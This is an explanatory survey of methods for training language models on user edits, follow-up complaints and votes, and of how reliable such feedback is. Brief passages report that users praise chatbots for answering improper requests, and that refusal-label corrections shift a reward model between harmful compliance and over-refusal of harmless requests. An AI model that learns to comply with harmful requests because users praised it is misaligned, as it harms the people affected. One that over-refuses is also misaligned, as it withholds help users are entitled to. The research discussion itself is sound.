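Besides SFT and DPO, the test included two combinations. One trained a single model on both losses at once. The other kept the trained models separate and used a bandit algorithm, which learns how good the options are as it chooses between them, to pick a model for each new request. The algorithm favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far but gives a bonus to models it has tried less often. It can therefore adapt to the user without further training.

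| Method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Email, thorough users | Email, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The figures are mean edit costs, so lower is better, and the columns show which kind of user edited the training data. The SFT results largely matched the theory. On summaries, SFT lowered the mean edit cost from 0.95 to 0.54 when users had fixed everything, but it barely helped when they had fixed only part. DPO depended less on thorough editing, and on email its mean edit cost was 0.34 with either kind of user.

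On summaries with thorough users, DPO raised the edit cost to 1.08, so the model needed more editing after training than before. This may be partly because the DPO models, and those trained on both losses, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The researchers cut off any answer, from any method, once it had repeated itself for 200 characters, so the table's figures are for trimmed answers. Without the trimming, users would presumably have had more to delete.

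Adding the SFT loss to DPO brought the cost on summaries down to 0.21. This is plausibly because DPO trains only on the gap in likelihood between the two versions, which can widen even while both become less likely, and the SFT loss keeps the edited version likely. On email, the combination and DPO alone were practically level with thorough users, and DPO alone was clearly better with partial ones. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time, the combination did better than DPO alone on email with thorough users (0.24 against 0.30), so DPO's tiny lead in that column is weak evidence that it works better.

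Misra and colleagues recommend the bandit as the most robust choice because its largest shortfall against the best method in any column was the smallest, at 0.159 versus 0.161 for the runner-up. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment supports combining SFT with preference training, at least for summaries, but it does not show that choosing between finished models works better than training one model on both losses.

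Simulated users made all the edits in this experiment. They never got tired, left halfway through, or knew a private fact such as Marta's name. Their preferences were about style and format, so the results do not show whether edits can teach a model to get facts right. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

*PREDICT* (2024) criticises the original preference lists because some items, such as "skillful foreshadowing", are too vague to affect the text much, while others, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The lists for four of the five types of article in the summarisation task also include "short", "brief" or "concise", so a model could save a good deal of editing just by writing less, without learning to tell the types apart.

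### Writing the preference down

The tasks come from an earlier study that used edits without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for inferring what a user wants from their past edits, and CIPHER, a method that does this in plain language.

When a user changes an answer by more than a set amount, CIPHER uses a language model to describe the preference that best explains the change. It stores the description with a numerical summary of the context. For the email to Marta, the description might be "informal greeting, first name". When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier contexts, merges their descriptions into one, and adds that to the prompt.

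Gao and colleagues give practical reasons for not changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning a large model separately for millions of users would be very expensive, and it could undo behaviour that the developer had tested for safety. Users can also read and correct a written preference. Each preference belongs to one user's history, which matters for protection against bad data, as a later section explains.

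In the test of CIPHER, GPT-4 wrote the answers and also simulated the user. Over 200 requests, CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for email, compared with GPT-4 without any learning. A version of GPT-4 given the true preferences needed far less editing still. CIPHER achieved a little over a third of that version's reduction on summaries and more than three quarters of it on email.

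Two of the less successful methods in the study inferred one general preference from edits in all contexts. On summaries, they led to about 65,000 and 58,000 token changes, compared with 48,000 with no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wrong preference can push the model further from what the user wants than having none. If a user wants bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a story for children's news, the average of the two serves them badly. A provider that pools edits from users with different tastes could have the same problem.

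The study also shows that a simulated user can behave very differently from a person. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit an answer, it always made changes, even if the answer already satisfied the preference. They had to first ask it, in a separate step, whether any edit was necessary.

Three people did edit some of the output, in a small check on 20 summaries from CIPHER and from the version with the true preferences. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged and 77% of the other version's. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so the check provides some evidence about CIPHER's output and very little about how people edit for themselves.

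### Edits by real people

Yao and colleagues, who devised SALT, studied the setting closest to that of a chat product. Two of them worked at Abridge, a company whose software turns recorded conversations between doctors and patients into draft medical notes. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts in a dashboard as part of their normal work, without special instructions from the researchers. The data covered 215 notes from 10 physicians. The researchers trained on 70 of these notes, divided into 1,279 short excerpts with their summaries.

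The users, who were editing drafts as part of their real work, changed only about 6% of the tokens. When the researchers compared drafts with summaries that people had written independently for another set of conversations, about 46% of the tokens differed. The two datasets are not entirely alike, but the contrast suggests that people who edit stay much closer to the draft than people who start from scratch. An edited answer may therefore show what the user would accept given that draft, rather than what they would have written themselves.

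SALT did a little better than plain SFT on these notes, raising the ROUGE-1 score from 57.8 to 58.4. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the new summaries share with the edited ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on the edits also made the model slightly worse at its original task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in older data, with the independent summaries treated as if they were edits, repaired most or all of that damage and raised the score on the new notes to 60.4.

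The researchers then compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2, a model with only 117 million parameters. SALT scored 39.4 on the same measure, SFT 38.1, and DPO 37.9 at its better setting. Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO beats SFT but not SALT. Whether DPO beats SFT is debatable, because it was ahead on some measures and behind on others. They attribute SALT's lead to the problem described above, that DPO penalises the whole rejected summary although most of its words also appear in the accepted one. That seems right for small edits, but a result from such a small model is weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would respond.

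Privacy rules kept human judges from seeing the edited notes, so people also could not check whether the changes helped these users. GPT-4 did the ranking instead, and it ranked the model trained with SALT above the original. Two medical students compared 25 summaries, but these came from the older dataset. The log also did not record why the doctors made their edits. Yao and colleagues recommend using corrections of errors to improve the general model and edits that reflect taste to personalise it, but they had no way to separate the two.

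Wang and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia collected far more edits, but from people with no personal need for the answers. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. Some wrote feedback on the answers, and separate groups then edited 14,461 answers to follow that feedback. Each editor also summarized the changes, which gave the researchers a stated reason for the edits that a product's log normally lacks.

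Even so, annotators in the early stages often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers had these edits redone, which gave them a good and a bad edit of the same answer to use as a preference pair.

Wang and colleagues used SFT to train a model to revise answers, showing it the original, the feedback and the human edit. In a substantial share of cases, the model returned the original unchanged. They suspect this happens because SFT adds up the loss token by token. If an editor has kept nearly every word, a model that copies the whole text gets nearly every token right and misses only the edits. To counter this, they added preference pairs in which the unchanged copy was the rejected answer.

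A chatbot that writes its answer from the request alone has no draft to copy, so this problem does not carry over directly, but it does show how a few important changes can get lost among hundreds of unimportant tokens. The project also differed from training on users' edits in its main purpose, which was to have one model draft an answer, another criticise it and a third revise it before the user sees it. The reported benchmark gains therefore do not show whether training on the edits would have improved a first draft.

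Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) collected another set of edits for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* by hiring professional writers to improve paragraphs by three leading models of the time. The writers largely agreed about what was wrong, and the researchers grouped the faults into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. The collection, LAMP, had 1,057 edited paragraphs in that paper and 1,282 in the next. In a large comparison, experts mostly preferred text edited by other experts to text edited by a model.

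The same researchers then used LAMP to build a reward model (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*). They took 1,000 of the edited paragraphs and made four training examples from each. In two, the model had to choose the better version, with the order of the versions swapped between them. In the other two, it had to rate the quality of a single version from 1 to 10. A fairly small model trained on these 4,000 examples chose the better text in 74% of the pairs in a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. Experts made most of those judgements, and ordinary internet users made the rest.

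This reward model could also score partly edited text. The researchers took test paragraphs with about eight edits each on average, undid all the edits, and then restored them one at a time. Each restored edit raised the median score by 0.2, although the model had been trained only on untouched drafts and fully edited versions. This is encouraging for using logs full of partial corrections, but every edit in this case came from a professional trying to improve the text.

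To test the scores on new material, the researchers had a fine-tuned model produce 20 revisions of a draft and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked the top-scoring revision against the original draft and a revision picked at random. The top-scoring revision did best, with a mean rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. This suggests that a modest number of careful edits can train a model to predict what such editors will like.

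It is less clear whether other people like the same things. On the part of the benchmark that came from ordinary internet users, the reward model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. No system in the comparison reached 60%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these judgements are broader and perhaps noisier than the experts', so the low score may reflect careless voting as well as different taste. A provider that trained on its customers' edits would learn from this broader group, whose judgements the reward model could hardly predict.

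## Can a model learn from the message a user sends next?

When a user responds to a chatbot's email draft with "too formal, I know her", the log contains the complaint but no better email, so a developer has to turn the complaint into training data. Most researchers use a second language model for this. A newer method uses only the chatbot itself and measures how its probabilities shift when the complaint is added to its prompt.

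### What users write next

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) distinguish five kinds of unprompted feedback. They took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback. The examples in the table are adapted to fit the email to Marta.

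| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Write a casual email to my supplier about the late order" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does it say which order is late?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a fix | "No, call her Marta" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

A developer can treat praise much like a thumbs-up and "That's wrong" much like a thumbs-down. If the user also supplies a fix, it suggests a better answer. When a user rephrases a request, the log contains two answers to nearly the same prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using these as a preference pair with the later answer marked as better, though it may not be.

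Users rarely praise a chatbot, probably because correcting it helps them get what they want and thanking it doesn't. Training data from follow-up messages therefore consists mostly of complaints.

### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 conversations and estimated that about 30% of conversations contain it. Later estimates vary widely, even though several use the same source, WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Users got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their logs.

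*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled by hand every follow-up in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. By its counts, 271 of the 327 follow-ups (83%) contained feedback.

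Part of the gap comes from definitions. Peng and colleagues call a message neutral if it doesn't explicitly express feedback, whereas Liu and colleagues also count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. They count the second half of "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" as negative. But definitions can't explain the whole gap. When Peng and colleagues checked some of their neutral messages by hand, about 14% were questions related to the previous answer. Counting all such messages as feedback would only raise the total from 18% to about 30%.

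The samples probably matter more. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations only from those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but at least 29 of the 34 had four or more user messages, while the average WildChat conversation has about two and a half turns. Long conversations contain much more feedback. Liu and colleagues found it in 109 of the 111 user messages that came fifth or later in a conversation. This may be because satisfied users leave, and those who stay are often still trying to get the same thing right.

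*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found the same pattern in WildChat as a whole. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups, as new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback. Among messages after the fifth turn, the share was 83%. The category is broad and includes messages that merely add a detail to the request. Using narrower criteria, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

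So the 83% in the hand-labelled sample is a poor guide to an ordinary log, where between a sixth and a third of follow-ups seems more likely, depending on how one treats messages that carry the task forward. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a proposal for adapting a model to one user, assumes that on average people like an answer better after giving feedback on it. But it also acknowledges that a follow-up "may advance the task rather than revise it". If a user asks for a drafted email in Spanish as well, a system that treats this as a complaint will train the model against a good draft.

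### Finding feedback automatically

Nobody can read a million conversations, so researchers give a language model a description of the categories and ask it to find the feedback. In an early attempt, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Mixtral, an open model, against their own labels. Mixtral flagged 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 matched the labels, and missed another 43 that the researchers had labelled. The researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable and ran the method on the full collection anyway, which gave them about 174,000 examples.

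Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for a different model, GPT-4o-mini. With this prompt, the model found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts that all contained some, but only 36% when it had to label every message in whole conversations. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 42% of the time. Labelling every follow-up as feedback would have scored about 83% on their counts, so the model and the annotators may have used different standards for what counts as feedback. These figures are best treated as rough, because accuracy was higher when the model also had to separate positive from negative feedback, which is impossible for a single set of predictions.

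A provider can miss some feedback without much harm because it has so many conversations. False alarms are more harmful because they put wrong labels in the training data.

### Training on praise

The simplest use of the results is to fine-tune a model on answers that people praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with 8,448 answers and Mistral-7B, which had only been pretrained. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons. When they trained on the same number of random chats, the figure was 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on any chat data, and the users' praise added perhaps three percentage points. Adding the complaints with KTO brought the figure to 79%.

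Users also sometimes praise answers that a model should not have given. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing improper requests, and some in LMSYS-Chat-1M used praise to encourage it to continue a harmful task. A developer who rewards every praised answer would also reward answers like these.

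### Rewriting the answer

Users who complain about an answer often say what to change. Shi and colleagues use these complaints to build preference pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. GPT-4 looks for complaints using nine criteria, such as factual errors and insufficient detail, and summarises what the user wanted. A model then writes a new answer with that summary in its instructions. In one version of the data, GPT-4 writes the preferred answer, and the chatbot's original answer is the rejected one. In the other, the model in training writes the preferred answer with the summary and the rejected answer without it.

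If the user replies "too formal, I know her", the summary might be "prefers an informal tone with people they know", and the new email might open with "Hello" and drop the stiff phrases. It could open with "Hi Marta" only if the name appeared in the conversation. The better answer is a model's guess at what the person wanted, unlike a user edit.

Shi and colleagues made 20,281 pairs and trained three models with SFT and then DPO. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with reference answers. The AlpacaEval figures here are win rates adjusted for length, unless marked as unadjusted, because the judge tends to favour long answers. The models improved by 5 to 14 points. As a control, the researchers also trained models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. The models trained on user feedback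 did better in five of six comparisons, by 1 to 4 points, and slightly worse in the sixth. The users' complaints may account for only some of that lead, since the two datasets also contain different prompts.

Jin and colleagues ran a closer control. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answers using the user's follow-up, then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the rewrites. They also gave the model a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. In the control, the model wrote new answers without seeing the old answer or the follow-up.

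| Test | Before training | Rewrites without feedback | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 21.8 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Comparison based on the user's history | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

Training without the feedback produced nearly all the improvement on the standard benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Adding the feedback gave a lead of 7.5 points on AlpacaEval before the adjustment for length but only half a point after it, which suggests that the feedback mainly made answers longer there. The lead in the last row is more convincing. In that test, a judge model read a user's past conversations and chose the answer the user would like, so the test could reward the trained model for learning users' tastes. In a smaller study, ten people also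 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 73% of cases, but the study didn't include a model trained without the feedback.

Two details of the set-up make the users' contribution harder to judge. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. Each follow-up therefore reacts to the replaced answer, and may complain about a fault that the new one doesn't have. They also used an existing reward model to remove rewrites that scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, training improved the model by only 2.5 points in the tests based on users' histories and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a reward model that these users had not trained.

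The same researchers tried the method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out a wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already checked the solutions, so the simulated users had reliable information about where the mistakes were, whereas a real user may say a step is wrong when it is correct.

### Turning messages into scores

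Peng and colleagues leave the answer as it is and use the follow-up to train a reward model. They sort follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discard the neutral level in the middle unless there is a good reason to think the user was pleased. This left about 186,000 answers with a label $y$ from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the score is

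$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. The advantage over rewriting is that the reward model can score new answers to new prompts, including answers no user has reacted to.

The reward model worked well as a guide for training. Llama-3.1-8B wrote fresh answers during DPO, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each batch. This raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when using an existing reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs. Using answers written in advance raised the average only to 58.6.

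Some of the labeling choices are questionable, however. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for missing information as mildly negative. "Does it say which order is late?" could therefore count as positive feedback on the draft in one dataset and negative in the other.

Complaints about refusals caused more trouble, because users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and a naive system then learns that refusing was a mistake. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. In tests where refusing was the right answer, the smaller of their two reward models chose the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, however, it chose the helpful answer 72% of the time with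 the corrections and 97% without. A few hundred labels, none of them deliberately poisoned, had greatly changed how often the model chose to refuse.

Training data was better when it came from more users. With the number of examples held constant, Peng and colleagues got better reward models from a larger group of users, and Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten.

### Rescoring the answer after the complaint

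*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a chatbot can often fix its answer once it has the user's complaint. If it can, the model's own probabilities already contain information about what was wrong. The method uses no detector, rewritten answer or reward model.

The method uses the conversation so far, $x$, the answer, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$. The model first computes the probability of each token in the answer given the conversation. The developer then adds the user's message to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and the model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write anything new. The training signal for token $y_i$ is the change in its log-probability:

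$$A_i = \log P_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log P_{\text{before}}(y_i).$$

Here $P_{\text{before}}$ is the token's probability without the user's message in the prompt, and $P_{\text{after}}$ is its probability with it. Both depend on the part of the answer before the token. If the message makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers the token's probability; if the message makes it more likely, training raises it. These updates apply to the model without the message in its prompt, so next time it should avoid the mistake before anyone complains. The researchers call this self-distillation, because distillation means training one model to imitate another and here the model imitates itself.

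In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." They show the resulting signal as colours, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
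| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

"YES" was fine, and its probability rises slightly. The mistake was to carry on after it, so the comma gets by far the largest penalty. Making the comma less likely makes the alternatives, such as stopping, more likely. The word "is" gets almost no penalty because it is still the natural word after "YES, water", whatever the user wanted. A thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the correct "YES". SALT, the method for learning from doctors' edits, also works token by token, but it needs the user's corrected text, whereas this method uses how the complaint changes the model's predictions.

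If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the probabilities should hardly change. In one example, the user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, and the signal is close to zero throughout. This is why the method can work without a detector. However, the researchers show this with only a small set of examples and don't measure how often it holds. A change of subject sometimes produced a weak positive signal.

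Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that this training maximises what the user wants. It assumes that the model updates on the message in the way Bayes' rule prescribes, so that

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x,y)}{p(o \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side compares the chance of the user's message after this answer with its chance overall. This gives the wrong result in the water example. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a long answer than after a plain "YES", so applying Bayes' rule strictly would make the long answer more probable. The method probably gets the right sign in practice because the prompt presents the message as guidance for the answer, not as evidence about which answer the user saw. The researchers describe their assumptions as idealised, and the experiments are a better reason to take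 the method seriously.

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from the feedback-rich part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in training were rescoring another model's text. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained about one point each on AlpacaEval.

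Trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4. The random conversations did little damage, but selecting conversations with feedback still helped. Differences of about a point on these benchmarks may be partly noise.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In tests with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned a user's preference for short, casual, beginner-friendly answers. After only 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself tell a well-meant message from a manipulative one.

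### Does the complaint itself help?

Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They collected conversations in which GPT-4o-mini had detected a complaint, then asked the same model to write two new answers for each. It wrote one from the user's request alone and the other after reading the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of answers or the other.

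On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, answers written with the complaint were better training data than answers written from the request alone in three of four comparisons, and equally good in the fourth. With data from WildChat, for example, Vicuna's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 after training on answers written with the complaint, and to 6.38 after training on the others. On WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are longer and more complex, the answers written with the complaint were worse every time. Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 23.4 after training on them, but rose to 28.0 after training on the answers written from the request alone. Mistral improved a great deal with either set, but it reached 51.7 without the complaints and only 31.8 with them.

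Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already clear and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows them less closely. The email to Marta shows how this could happen. The new draft is informal because the user said "I know her", but in training it appears next to the original request, which didn't mention that, so the model can only learn to assume that people know their suppliers. When someone later asks for a letter to a stranger and specifies what it should contain, that assumption could make the letter too informal.

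Self-distillation has the same weakness, since the complaint is missing from the prompt when the model next answers. In the water example, though, the user had asked for YES or NO from the start, so the complaint only repeated an instruction the model had ignored, and learning to obey it will help with other users too. Complaints of this kind may be the most useful for a general model, but none of these researchers separated them from complaints that add new information.

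The two results don't really contradict each other. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared a model before and after training. Liu and colleagues tested whether the complaint added anything to answers from a stronger model, which is a harder test. Liu and colleagues' method also depended on a poor detector, used SFT on whole answers and started from weaker models, any of which could have hidden a benefit. When Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DPO, the feedback made almost no difference on standard benchmarks and a moderate difference when the judge knew the user's history.

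No one has yet tested self-distillation as strictly. A researcher could replace each complaint with one from an unrelated conversation, or with a general reminder to follow the user's instructions, and train the model in the same way. If Qwen3-8B still reached 51.9, the improvement would have come from the model's existing abilities, not from what the users said.

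## How reliable is feedback from ordinary users?

Every method described so far treats a user's reaction as evidence about the answer, but that evidence can be wrong. Users make random errors, such as clicking the wrong thumb or skimming one of two answers. They may not know enough to notice a mistake. Many share a preference for long answers, neat formatting, a confident tone or agreement with their own opinions, which have little to do with quality. And the people who give feedback may want different things from those who don't. A provider can reduce some, but not all, of these problems by collecting more data.

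### Which mistakes cancel out

Suppose one draft of the email to Marta gives the right order number, another gives a wrong one, and users vote on which is better. The table shows how likely the majority is to choose the correct draft if everyone votes independently.

| How people vote | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses correctly 70% of the time and slips otherwise | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
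| One person in ten knows the order number and the rest guess | 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% choose the wrong draft because it is longer | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Random slips cancel out quickly. Errors from ignorance cancel out more slowly, as long as people who don't know the answer guess at random. If they trust the wrong number because the draft sounds confident, their ignorance has the same effect as the shared taste in the last row, and extra votes only make the wrong result more certain. A provider rarely has 101 votes on one email, but the same reasoning applies because training combines judgements of many similar answers.

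*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters consistently favour certain wording, a reward model may learn to reward the wording itself, and that a larger dataset won't reliably prevent this. Ratings of emotional support contain a similar shared error. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average scores than trained experts on 18 of 21 measures of empathy. Adding more such workers probably wouldn't correct the averages. Users who praise a chatbot for answering improper requests also bias the feedback in the same direction as one another.

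Feedback can also mislead when every vote is sincere, because the users who volunteer it may not be representative. Imagine that hobbyists make up 10% of a chatbot's users but cast 80% of the votes. If 70% of hobbyists and 40% of everyone else like answers with tables, tables win 64% of the votes, although only 43% of users like them. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would only make the 64% estimate more precise. The provider could correct the bias by giving other users' votes more weight, but only if it knew who the hobbyists were and had enough votes from everyone else.

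### How often judges agree

Nobody can look up the true quality of an email, so researchers usually measure how often people agree about it. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when judging answers for InstructGPT. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, an early set of preference pairs from Anthropic. When Wu asked 50 paid participants to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

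These rates understate how often a single judge is right. If two judges each choose the better answer with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Agreement of 73% then corresponds to judges who are right about 84% of the time, and 63% to judges who are right about 75% of the time. But the formula assumes that one answer really is better. It also fails when judges share a bias, because they can agree often and still be wrong.

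Many studies measure agreement with statistics called kappa and alpha, which are 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had six paid German speakers label TikTok comments for hate speech. Pairs of them agreed only moderately, with a mean kappa of 0.47. Yet an independent expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of a sample of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. Taking the majority label clearly helped, but these six workers were the ones who passed a qualification stage, out of eight recruited, and a chat product doesn't screen its users this way.

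Crowds do worse on other tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from crowd workers and language models with those of the human coders in 14 research papers. Mean agreement with the coders, measured by alpha, was 0.199 for the crowd and 0.329 for the models. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 cases. In the study of empathy, the median agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.33.

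Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement among trained experts rating emotional-support replies had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. Where experts disagree as much as they did on endorsement, a user who disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold to their choices. Participants chose the better of two answers, then explained the choice on a second page. In 200 trials, the second page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of those trials, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while they are being asked about them. That may be true, but the second page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which text they had chosen.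 The experiment is better evidence that people forget unfamiliar text than that their original choices were arbitrary.

### What anonymous votes measure

The best-known public source of users' choices is Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The total had passed three million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in 2025.

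Arena mainly produces a ranking of models, which it makes by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes, with one hidden score for each model instead of one for each answer. Each vote for a winner is also a preference pair, and the voters choose their own prompts. Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a famous company, but they can still favour the longer or better-formatted answer.

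To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students acted as experts, spending three to five minutes on each comparison and checking facts with a search engine.

| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
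| Arena voter and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors. These mistakes made GPT-4 Turbo look less dominant than it was. Voters preferred it to Llama 2 in 81.2% of comparisons, while the two experts did so in 89.4% and 86.9%. The models still ranked in the same order, which may be enough for a leaderboard. But a company that trains on individual votes has more reason to worry about a false statement that won because nobody checked it. The test also used pairs in which one model was much stronger, so agreement may well be lower when the models are closer in ability.

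Arena's voters differ from typical chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. People who only want help with an everyday task, such as writing a message about a late order, have little reason to visit Arena.

Users' standards can change even when the models do not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In the 14 pairs judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among returning voters, as far as network addresses could identify them, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than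 newcomers in 2023. The most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations.

Voters' choices between the two models hardly changed, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A voter can decide which of two emails is better without deciding whether either is good enough, and only the second judgement depends on a standard that changes over time. This is an argument for collecting preference pairs, because a thumbs-down from 2024 does not mean quite the same as one from 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that people keep rating some unchanged models as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average upward trend shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

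### Stars and searches at eBay

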